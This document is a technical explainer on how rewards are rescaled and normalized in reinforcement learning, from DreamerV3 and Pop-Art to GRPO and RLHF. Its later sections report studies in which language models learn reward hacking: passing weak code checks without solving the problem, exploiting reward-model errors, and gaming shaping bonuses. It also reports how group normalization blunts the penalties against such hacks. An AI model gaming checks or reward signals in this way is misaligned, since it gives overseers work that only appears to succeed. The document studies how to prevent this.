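This function turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,000 into 6.9, leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged, and also works for negative rewards. Because the function never changes, the agent doesn't need output preservation.

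Compression can reverse a choice between a sure reward and a gamble, as the square root did for the sure 3 points and the coin toss for 10 or nothing. The logarithm would also reverse it if the network learned the average compressed return. The toss would average 1.2 on the compressed scale, which converts back to 2.3 points, less than the sure 3.

DreamerV3 avoids this by having its critic, the part that estimates values, assign a probability to each of many fixed return levels, or bins. The bins get further apart as returns grow. If two neighbouring bins were at 6.4 and 19.1, a return of 10 would be represented as 72% on the first and 28% on the second, which averages to 10. The critic learns to match these percentages. To estimate a value, it multiplies each bin's probability by the bin's value in original points and adds up the results. For the coin toss, that gives the correct value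 of 5. The size of the learning update depends on the errors in the probabilities, not on the size of the returns.

The agent's policy needs a second adjustment. DreamerV3 rewards its policy for staying somewhat random, so that it keeps exploring, and this bonus has the same weight in every task. If returns were in the thousands, the bonus would hardly matter. Hafner and colleagues therefore divide the advantage by a measure of the spread of returns:

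(R − V)/max(1, S)

Here R is the return, V is the critic's estimate, and S is a running average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns. If those percentiles are 20 and 120, S is 100, and an advantage of 30 becomes 0.3. This resembles range adaptation but leaves out the most extreme returns. If S used the full range, a few unusually lucky episodes could shrink the scaled advantages from all the others.

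The divisor never falls below 1. When rewards are rare, nearly all returns may be zero, and the small differences between them are mostly errors in the critic's estimates. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.01 would make these errors a hundred times larger, and they could then outweigh the exploration bonus when the agent needs to explore.

Because of the lower limit, DreamerV3's behavior depends on the designer's choice of units for reward. If real returns ran from 0 to 0.01, the policy would receive signals of at most about 0.01. If the designer multiplied all rewards by 1,000, the same returns would run from 0 to 10, and the signals would reach about 1. The exploration bonus would then carry about a hundred times less weight relative to reward. Using the limit amounts to assuming that differences in return well below 1 are probably noise.

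Using the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. When Hafner and colleagues removed its components one at a time on 14 tasks, return scaling was the second most important stabilizing technique, after part of the world model's training objective and followed by the binned predictions. Each technique was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others.

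### Subtracting the average reward

The methods so far deal mostly with the scale of rewards, but a large average can also cause trouble. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give an example with three states, A, B and C, which follow each other in a loop. Moving from A to B earns 3, and the other moves earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 per step. They compare ordinary values with values learned after subtracting that average from every reward:

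| Discount factor | Ordinary values of A and B | Centered values of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 and 3.93 | 1.15 and −1.07 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 and 8.97 | 1.07 and −1.03 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 and 98.99 | 1.01 and −1.01 |

The values of states A and B always differ by about 2, but the ordinary values grow with the discount factor γ, because each includes the average reward divided by 1 − γ. When γ is 0.99, a 2% error in either value is enough to hide the difference. Centering removes the average-reward term, which is the same for every state.

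Naik and colleagues tested this on a task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs waiting for a limited number of servers. With a discount factor of 0.999, a standard agent's learned values reached about 1,434, compared with about 0.5 for an agent with centered rewards. Unlike the centered agent, the standard agent also got worse as the discount factor approached 1, and it learned quite differently when the researchers added a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward.

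Centering requires a good estimate of the average reward. A simple running average works when the agent is learning about the policy it is following, but if it is learning about a different policy, the average comes from the wrong behaviour. In one test, the estimate settled at around 0.5 when the correct figure was 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of that size shifts every value by 25. Naik and colleagues reduce this problem by updating the average with the prediction error instead of the raw reward.

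Centering is meant for tasks that never end, because subtracting a constant from every reward can change the best policy in a task that ends. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) makes the same restriction when it proves that shifts in reward don't affect its training method. Pop-Art can safely subtract a mean even in tasks that end, because it subtracts the mean from the prediction target and adds it back to the estimate, while centering subtracts it from the reward and never adds it back.

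### Range normalization as an engineering method

The preprint *Achieving Scale-Invariant Reinforcement Learning Performance with Reward Range Normalization* presents artificial agents that use the range rule Bavard and Palminteri tested on people.

The main benefit is more consistent exploration. Many agents choose the best option more consistently when rewards are larger, so a standard agent explores too much when rewards are small and too little when they are large. L'Hôtellier (2024), describing the model in a series of posts, reports that adjusting how strongly the standard agent favors better options only changes which reward sizes it handles well. The range-normalized agent performed consistently at every reward size. A version that updates its minimum and maximum as it learns also coped with noisy rewards, rewards that changed, and tasks with several steps.

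These results are promising for simple choice problems, but the baseline is a classical agent that doesn't adapt at all, which is much weaker than Pop-Art or DreamerV3. The method also changes the reward itself. An agent that has learned that an option worth 10 is the best available stores its value as 1. When the maximum rises to 20, that value should drop to 0.5, but without output preservation it stays at 1 until the agent tries the option again. Using a separate range for each context would bring back the human error of preferring the best 10-cent option to a more valuable €1 option.

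### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods for control tasks often combine a simple divisor with a binned critic like DreamerV3's. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimbaV2, which divides each reward by the running standard deviation of returns or by a figure based on the largest return so far, whichever is greater. The second figure keeps returns within the range of the critic's bins. Lee and colleagues chose not to subtract the mean, which avoids the problem that centering causes in tasks that end. SimbaV2 outperformed earlier methods across 57 control tasks, although it also changed how the network normalizes its weights and internal signals.

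When one network learns many tasks, large rewards in one task can dominate its training. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) divides the rewards in each task by the best return the agent has achieved there so far. In experiments with nine humanoid movement tasks, this only partly evened out the training signals, and adding a binned critic balanced them much better. The larger network accounted for about 60% of the method's improvement, more than reward scaling did.

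SimbaV2 and the multi-task method both rescale rewards directly. When their divisors grow, the critic's existing estimates are too high until it relearns them, which is the problem Pop-Art was designed to prevent. Dividing by a record return probably keeps this manageable, because records become rarer as training goes on. *K-Score* (2026) argues that relying on running averages is a more general weakness, since the rewards an agent receives change as its policy improves. It proposes treating each return as a noisy measurement of an underlying signal and tracking that signal with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a quantity that changes over time.

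A learning rule can also acquire its own way of handling reward scale. Luo examined Disco103, an update rule found by computer search that outperformed human-designed rules on Atari. The rule compresses values with a fixed function similar to a square root and carries a memory from one update to the next. On Catch, it scored at least 0.8 with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times their usual size. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, the rule failed with rewards below their usual size, and its score at a thousandth of that size fell from 0.83 to 0.004.

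The memory appears to hold information about the scale of rewards. Luo copied memories into new agents with rewards at a thousandth of their usual size and then held them fixed. Agents with a memory from the same scale scored 0.93, while those with a memory from rewards a million times larger scored 0.02. Agents whose mismatched memory could change during training scored 0.53. The memory's benefit depends on the task, however. In a simplified version of Breakout, the rule worked at all five tested scales, with or without its memory.

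Disco103's compression can also be less accurate than DreamerV3's, because it averages its predictions on the compressed scale and only then converts the result back to points. This causes no error when the target is always the same, but for the coin toss it would give about 3.7 points instead of 5. An agent that relied on this estimate would wrongly prefer a guaranteed 4 points. The effect on Disco103's behaviour is unclear, because the rule also trains a separate policy.

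The same problem arises with language models, because each prompt is in effect its own small task. *EasyPPO* (2026) trains a critic to predict how well a model's answer will score, and divides the critic's loss for each prompt by the standard deviation of that prompt's returns. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a prompt the model solves half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one it solves 99% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore increases the second prompt's influence fivefold relative to the first. This affects only how the critic learns and leaves the rewards unchanged. Other methods have no critic and normalize each reward against the rewards for other attempts at the same prompt.

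## What happens when rewards are normalized within a group of attempts?

The best-known method that compares a language model's attempts at a prompt with each other, instead of training a critic, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. For each attempt, it calculates

advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

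Here r is the attempt's reward, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times, and an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

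Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant from 2025, subtracts the mean but omits the division. The table compares the two methods for groups of eight:

| Correct attempts | GRPO: correct, wrong | Dr. GRPO: correct, wrong | GRPO update | Dr. GRPO update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.88, −0.13 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
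| 7 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.13, −0.88 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The last two columns follow from a result by Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They prove that each update moves the model away from its wrong answers and towards its correct ones, by an amount proportional to the group's standard deviation under GRPO and to the square of that deviation under Dr. GRPO. An evenly split group produces the largest update under both methods. This update is 2.3 times as large as the update from a group with one correct attempt under Dr. GRPO, but only 1.5 times as large under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, therefore shifts training towards prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

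### A different objective

With very large groups, this shift amounts to a change in what the training maximizes. Let p be the model's chance of solving a prompt. Without division, the average update follows the gradient of p, which is the direction in which small changes to the network's weights raise p fastest. The standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it gives

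(gradient of p) / √(p(1 − p))

The derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). By the chain rule, the divided update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also proves. GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over all prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate p.

The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the weight that GRPO gives to a small gain in p. It is about 10 at p = 0.01, 2 at p = 0.5, and 10 again at p = 0.99. Suppose one change to the network could raise one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2%, and another change could raise a different prompt's from 50% to 53%. The second change adds more correct answers, but GRPO favours the first because it adds 0.083 to the objective, while the second adds 0.060.

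When rewards are pass/fail, the transformed success rate always rises with p, so the division can't change which answers to a single prompt are best. It matters when improving on one prompt means improving less on another. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) add that a model able to solve every prompt would reach the same result under either objective. They show that other common methods imply other transformations. For example, training only on correct attempts comes close to maximizing the logarithm of p, which gives a gain at p = 0.01 a weight of 100. They see no reason to prefer any of these transformations to the plain success rate.

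Real groups are much smaller than this theory assumes. At p = 0.01, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, and those groups contribute nothing. Including them lowers GRPO's average weight to about 2.6 at p = 0.01, compared with 1.9 at p = 0.5, so the hard prompt gets 1.4 times as much weight instead of five times.

Bay and Yearick estimated the overall effect from the success rates of the language model Llama 3.1 8B on 215,608 maths problems. With very large groups, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 14% of training updates without division and 25% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, division raised their share only from 14% to 17%.

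In the simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division and 0.88 without it. This is weak evidence that division helps with hard problems, because each prompt had its own parameter, so training on one prompt could not affect another as it can in a shared network. Part of the gap may also arise because omitting division at least halves every update unless the designer raises the learning rate.

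### Small differences become large ones

Pass/fail rewards limit how small the standard deviation of a mixed group can be. Graded scores have no such limit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gaps are ten times larger in the first group, but division gives both groups the same advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out the extreme case, in which seven of eight attempts tie and one scores slightly higher. The higher one has an advantage of 2.47 and the others have −0.35, however small the difference. (These figures are slightly lower than those in the table for one correct attempt, because some versions of GRPO divide by one less than the group size when they calculate the variance.)

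A designer might expect to control a minor bonus by multiplying it by a small coefficient. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how group normalization can defeat this. He trained language models of three sizes on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where an agent earned 10 for completing a task and nothing for failing. Because successes were rare, he added a bonus for predicting what the agent would observe next. At each step, a program scored the prediction Φ from 0 to 1, and the agent received

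λ(Φ now − Φ at the previous step)

with λ = 0.1. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel, so the bonus can never add up to more than 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. It looks like potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The guarantee doesn't apply, however, because Φ depends on the agent's own predictions and not only on the state of the environment.

The trouble comes from groups in which every attempt fails. Let C be the task reward that they share, and let s be the sum of an attempt's changes in Φ. The attempt's total reward is then C + λs. The group mean is C + λ × (mean of s), and the standard deviation is λ × (standard deviation of s). The advantage is therefore

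λ(s − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s + ε)

λ cancels out when ε is negligible. If four failed attempts have sums of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.01. With ε at one millionth, as in Wang's software, λ would have to fall below about 0.000005 to halve these advantages.

The bonus dominates when the agent has no successful attempt to learn from. If the last attempt had also earned the 10 points, the standard deviation would have been about 4.3, and the gap between neighbouring failures would have shrunk from 0.9 to about 0.005.

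As the agent learns to make its surroundings predictable, it succeeds less often, so more groups consist entirely of failures, which reinforces the same behaviour. In ALFWorld, Wang's agents ended up predicting perfectly, using all 50 permitted steps and completing no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an animal that wants to avoid surprise doesn't sit in a dark room. The agents gave up rewards of 10 for a bonus of at most 0.1, so their total reward collapsed along with their success rate, which means this was not reward hacking in the usual sense.

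All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the ordinary division collapsed, across three model sizes and several coefficients and group sizes. In a synthetic environment where agents barely succeeded to begin with, training stalled instead. When Wang set λ to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages in all-failure groups stayed between about 7 and 9 with no trend, and success ended at 1% or lower each time. These advantages are larger than in the example above because his software calculated the standard deviation over all the steps in a group, up to 200, instead of over four totals, but the coefficient cancels in the same way.

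When Wang removed the division but kept the bonus, success late in training was 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the bonus. Removing both gave 52.6%, so without the division, the bonus seems to have neither helped nor hurt. Most of these figures come from single runs, and Wang found that healthy runs of the same method could differ by 4 to 17 points. That variation is too small to explain the 50-point difference between collapse and recovery, but large enough to make the smaller comparisons unreliable.

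Several further tests support his explanation:

| Change to the training | Success late in training |
|---|---|
| Bonus and division | 1.0% |
| Bonus, but no division | 51.6% |
| Bonus and division, without all-failure groups | 39.6% |
| Random bonus with the same variability, and division | 23.4% |

The random bonus did harm but never drove success to zero, presumably because the agent couldn't learn to earn it. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts also avoided the collapse, which suggests that dividing within small groups caused it. Removing the bonus or the division after an agent had collapsed did not reverse the collapse.

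This can happen even when the attempts in a group aren't all failures. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with graded scores, the same bonus cut success from 60% to 1% in an easy version and from 29% to 0.5% in a hard one. The task scores within a group could still be close enough for differences in the bonus to outweigh differences in the scores.

### Large penalties become small ones

Division also limits how strongly a very bad score can count. Suppose K − 1 attempts score 0 and one scores −M. The mean is −M/K and the standard deviation, with the K − 1 version of the variance, is M/√K. The bad attempt's advantage is

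(−M + M/K) / (M/√K) = −(K − 1)/√K

M cancels, just as λ did. For K = 16, the penalized attempt has an advantage of −3.75 whether the penalty is 10 or 10 million, and every other attempt has an advantage of +0.25. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that no attempt in a group of this size can have a lower advantage than −3.75. If the other scores vary, a large enough penalty also makes their advantages nearly equal, because it increases the standard deviation by which the whole group is divided.

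This matters when a designer tries to penalize reward hacking. Li and colleagues trained models on programming tasks with a weak check that a model could pass without solving the problem. A stronger check detected such hacks, but the researchers assumed that designers had the resources to run it on only some of the attempts. A standard statistical remedy is to check attempts at random and enlarge the correction for each hack caught. If the check covers 28% of attempts, each correction is multiplied by 1/0.28, or about 3.6. On average, this has the same effect on the rewards as checking every attempt.

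Without division, it also has the same average effect on the update. With division, the enlarged penalty runs into the limit, while the hacks that escaped the check benefit from sharing a group with a very low score. Li and colleagues calculate what happens in a group of four hacks and four honest failures. In terms of the average advantage of a hack, their results are:

| Checking | Average advantage of a hack |
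|---|---|
| None | +0.94 |
| All passing attempts | −0.94 |
| 28% at random, with enlarged corrections | +0.03 |

The random checks remove most of the reinforcement for hacking but do almost nothing to train the model to stop. In training runs that began with hacks in about a quarter of attempts, enlarged corrections without division reduced hacking to below 1% of late attempts in all three runs. In the one run with division, 19% of late attempts were still hacks.

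Division can also make a mild penalty more effective. Suppose every passing attempt in a group is a hack and the strong check catches them all. If the hacks receive the same reward as honest failures, all rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If the hacks receive even slightly less, division enlarges the difference, so the model is trained away from hacking as strongly as it would be with a large penalty. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a reward of −0.25 for caught hacks suppressed hacking, as −2.5 had done.

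By the same arithmetic, GRPO reinforces a hack especially strongly when it succeeds where nearly everything else fails. If only one attempt in a group of 16 passes, that attempt has an advantage of 3.75. If eight pass, each has an advantage of 0.97. The first advantage is 3.9 times the second, but it would be only 1.9 times as large without dividing by the standard deviation.

Li and colleagues used this to decide which groups to check. They checked entire groups, starting with those that had the fewest passing attempts, and gave a moderate penalty to the hacks they caught. On one set of programming problems, this nearly eliminated hacking in all three runs. When groups were checked in random order, with the same rule for the number of checks, 36 to 52% of late attempts were still hacks. The targeted method worked with division, so a designer can penalize hacks without giving up GRPO. On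 another set of problems, it also worked without division, and the share of correct answers late in training was then 4 to 11 percentage points higher, though the answers were longer and more checks were needed.

### Noisy scores

Many tasks have no automatic checker, so designers train a separate reward model to score answers. Its scores contain errors, which dividing by the group's spread can magnify. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each score as true quality plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true quality of the answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for about 1% of the variance in their scores. If the answers to another prompt are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.01, noise accounts for about 99%. Division gives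 both groups of scores the same spread, so the second prompt influences the model about as much as the first, even though the differences between its scores are almost entirely noise.

The researchers tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, using scores from a reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts. The model also gave slightly more varied answers. Removing the division made little difference with pass/fail rewards in mathematics. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* also reports faster learning without division when scores are graded, but that comparison multiplied the undivided advantages by 6, so the size of the updates may have contributed.

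A designer can also keep the division and leave out the groups most likely to contain noise. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, rank prompts by the variance of their rewards before each update and train only on those with the highest variance. This improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and writing code. They argue that when rewards barely differ, other terms in the training objective, such as a bonus for random behaviour, dominate the update, and the model learns to produce reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on the prompt.

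### Overconfident predictions

In the examples so far, each answer had a fixed quality, even if the scores measured it imperfectly. When a task's outcomes are themselves random, division can change which answer is best for a single prompt. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to estimate the probability that an experiment would have a particular result. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, so a model does best on average by reporting the true probability.

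Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the model's attempts all lie close to 0.8. Training scores all the attempts in a group against the same outcome. If the outcome is yes, an attempt that predicted 0.81 scores about 0.0125 more than one that predicted 0.80. If the outcome is no, it scores about 0.05 less. The loss is four times as large as the gain but happens a quarter as often, so the two balance and the model stays at 0.8.

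GRPO's division removes this balance. When the result is no, the scores vary four times as much, so GRPO divides them by a number four times as large. An unusually high prediction now gains about as much from a yes as it loses from a no. Since yes is four times as common, the model learns to predict higher and higher probabilities. For an outcome with a probability below 0.5, it learns to predict lower and lower probabilities.

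Bereket and Leskovec saw this in simulated data, where GRPO drove predictions to the highest or lowest value available. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a trait of a cell, using results from real CRISPR experiments. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the outcomes occurred:

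| Method | Simulated data | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 |

In the gene experiments, the two methods were almost equally accurate at predicting whether an effect was more likely than not (67% and 68%), so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. Two other standard training methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation also gave well-calibrated predictions.

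The problem arises because the scale depends on the outcome. Dividing every reward for a prompt by one fixed number would have preserved the balance at 0.8. The dopamine neurons Tobler and colleagues recorded seem to avoid this error, since their scale came from the picture the monkey saw before the juice arrived.

### When division helps

The main argument for division is that it sets a suitable step size for each prompt. Large steps can overshoot where the slope of the objective changes quickly. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple type of model that this curvature is at most proportional to p(1 − p). It can therefore be high for prompts that the model solves half the time, but must be low for those that it nearly always solves or fails. Dividing by √(p(1 − p)) gives smaller steps for the first kind of prompt and larger steps for the second.

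This account uses the same equation as the arcsine objective and is compatible with it. If training on one prompt has no effect on the others, changing the prompts' weights changes only how fast the model learns each one. Ge and colleagues assume that prompts don't affect each other when they prove that GRPO can learn faster than the same method without division. They found that this was nearly true at the start of training, but updates for different prompts interfered more as training went on. Their theory also assumes pass/fail rewards, so it doesn't cover a bonus like Wang's.

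In their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school maths problems learned faster with division than without it. After 300 steps, its training accuracy was about 3 points higher on easy problems and 7 points higher on hard ones, though the gap then narrowed. Division made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems. The advantage returned when they trained the larger model on harder problems, which fits their prediction that division helps most when the unsolved prompts differ in difficulty.

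Other comparisons found smaller effects. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% on school maths problems with division, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO. The model was still improving when these runs ended at 80 steps. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), Gao, Shi and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the range of human answers to survey questions. With two attempts per question, division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, yet the model's error was similar with division (0.508) and without it (0.491). Both versions did badly because subtracting the group mean had already removed the reward for giving different answers.

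*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) offers a reason why dividing by the standard deviation often matters little. With pass/fail rewards and at most 16 attempts, a group with both passes and failures has a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.5, so division changes the relative influence of two such groups by a factor of about two at most. The paper also compared the methods on simulated control tasks with graded rewards, where standard deviations within each task were often similar. Scores with and without division were nearly identical on most tasks. Division did worse in one version of a pendulum task, and the paper warns that it gives starting positions with almost equal returns as much weight as those from which the agent has most to learn.

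### The constant in the denominator

For graded rewards, the effect of division depends heavily on ε. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.001, GRPO multiplies the differences by 1,000 when ε is close to zero, but by only about 10 when ε = 0.1. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.4, the same increase in ε lowers the multiplier only from 2.5 to 2. Davis and Recht show that for pass/fail rewards, increasing ε moves the objective from the arcsine transformation back towards the plain success rate.

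The additive constant in the brain's divisive normalization formula has the same role as Wang's ε, but it is much larger relative to the rewards. The constant that Yamada and colleagues fitted to orbitofrontal neurons was comparable to the rewards their monkeys received, while Wang's ε of one millionth was far smaller than any difference in reward that mattered. DreamerV3's lower limit of 1 on its divisor is a closer match for the neural constant.

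A larger ε has to suit the units of the reward, as DreamerV3's limit does. *Many Right Answers* analyses dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. This adjusts to the units automatically, and groups with small differences in reward still have a correspondingly small influence. Raising ε also can't restore the effect of a very large penalty, because the penalty makes the standard deviation so large that ε no longer matters.

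## Does limiting the size of rewards reduce reward hacking?

Rescaling can't make a mistaken reward right. A limit on reward might still help if the worst mistakes are among the highest scores, and in one common kind of training they often are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. The difference between two scores, r and r′, gives the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer:

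1 / (1 + e^−(r − r′))

This S-shaped function, the sigmoid, gives 50% for equal scores, 73% for a lead of 1 point and 98% for a lead of 4.

### Why the highest scores mislead

Choosing the answer with the highest score also favors errors that raise the score. If a score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of the gap between an answer's score and the mean score is error. An answer that scores 1 point above the mean is overrated by 0.5 points on average, and one that scores 6 points above it is overrated by 3. This effect alone would make quality rise more slowly than the score, but it wouldn't make quality fall.

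Quality can fall because very high-scoring answers tend to be unusual, and the reward model was trained mostly on ordinary ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 answers to each school maths problem and kept the highest-scoring one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers and fell to 71.5% at 512. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

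Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, saw a similar pattern during training. The reward model's predicted preference for the trained model's answers over reference answers agreed with an outside judge's preference until the prediction reached about 80%, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1.4 points. Above that level, it predicted the judge's preference poorly.

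A ceiling on reward removes the incentive to raise the score above it. With a ceiling of 5, raising a score from 3 to 5 adds 2 points of reward, but raising it from 5 to 20 adds nothing. Using the sigmoid itself as the reward weakens the incentive more gradually. Going from level with the reference answer to 1 point ahead adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from 4 points ahead to 5 adds only 0.011.

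### Reward size and the penalty for change

Designers usually restrain the pursuit of high scores in another way too, by penalizing the model for departing from a reference model, typically a copy from before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models differ. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to

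(reference probability) × exp(r/β)

Multiplying every reward by c turns the last factor into exp(cr/β), and so does dividing β by c. For example, the reference model might give answer A 1% of the time and answer B 99% of the time, with A's reward 3 points higher. When β is 1, the best policy gives A 17% of the time. Doubling the rewards or halving β raises this to 80%. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

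Dividing rewards by 20 without changing β therefore makes the penalty for departing from the reference model 20 times stronger relative to the reward. But two set-ups with the same optimum can still train differently. For example, if a designer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference model and repeats this for k rounds, the final policy is the same as if β had been k times smaller from the start. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that such resets steer training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate.

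The exponential also explains why errors in scoring the top answers matter most. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a simplified model in which scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, 63% of the best policy's answers come from the original top tenth. They show that a reward model can score most other answers wrongly and still produce close to the best achievable result at moderate values of KL, as long as it ranks this top portion correctly.

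The safe amount of departure depends on how much the reward model has learned. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true reward first rises with the square root of the KL and later stalls or declines. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias add that the maximum KL a designer should allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, so a hundred times more data justifies just 4.6 more units. Their formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although they used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

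### When rare errors are huge

The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed scores, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

The proof uses a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally gives an answer with a huge score. In the table, this policy gives an answer scoring above t with probability 10/t, which raises the average reward by about 10 or more. The heavy-tailed reference model gives such an answer with probability 1/t³, and the light-tailed one with probability e^−t.

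| Score exceeded (t) | How often | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the hack becomes rarer and more extreme. The policy gains 10 points of measured reward, while at least 99% of its answers are no better than before. With a light tail, the same gain always requires about 10 units of KL. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself has a light tail but no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise quality indefinitely.

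The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Even after a search for high-scoring text strings, using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by only 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual cause of reward hacking in RLHF. Since quality does decline in practice, they suspect that the reward models' errors aren't independent of quality.

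A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an answer that appears 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average. Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with the Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on answers whose probability has risen many times over. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, one version of this divergence gives 11.5 and 16.1, so the penalty grows as the hack becomes more extreme.

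### Several ways to rescale the same reward

Fu and colleagues compared rescaling methods by training Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a critic. After one pass through about 33,000 training examples, another language model compared the trained model's answers with answers from the same model before reinforcement learning. A win rate of 50% means no change. The win rates are adjusted for length because judges tend to favour long answers.

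| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Running mean subtracted, then divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Position between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the lead over reference answers | 70.8% | 1,207 |

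The first three methods collapsed. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, a model trained on raw scores produced grand technical phrases with almost no meaning. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave 60.7% without any limit on reward, so limiting rewards is not the only remedy.

The table shows each model at a fixed point in training, and most of the collapsed models would have performed better earlier. Fu and colleagues say the sigmoid does little to raise a model's best win rate but mainly keeps the win rate high for longer, which makes it easier to stop training in time. In a second epoch, performance declined with the minimum–maximum method but held up with the sigmoid.

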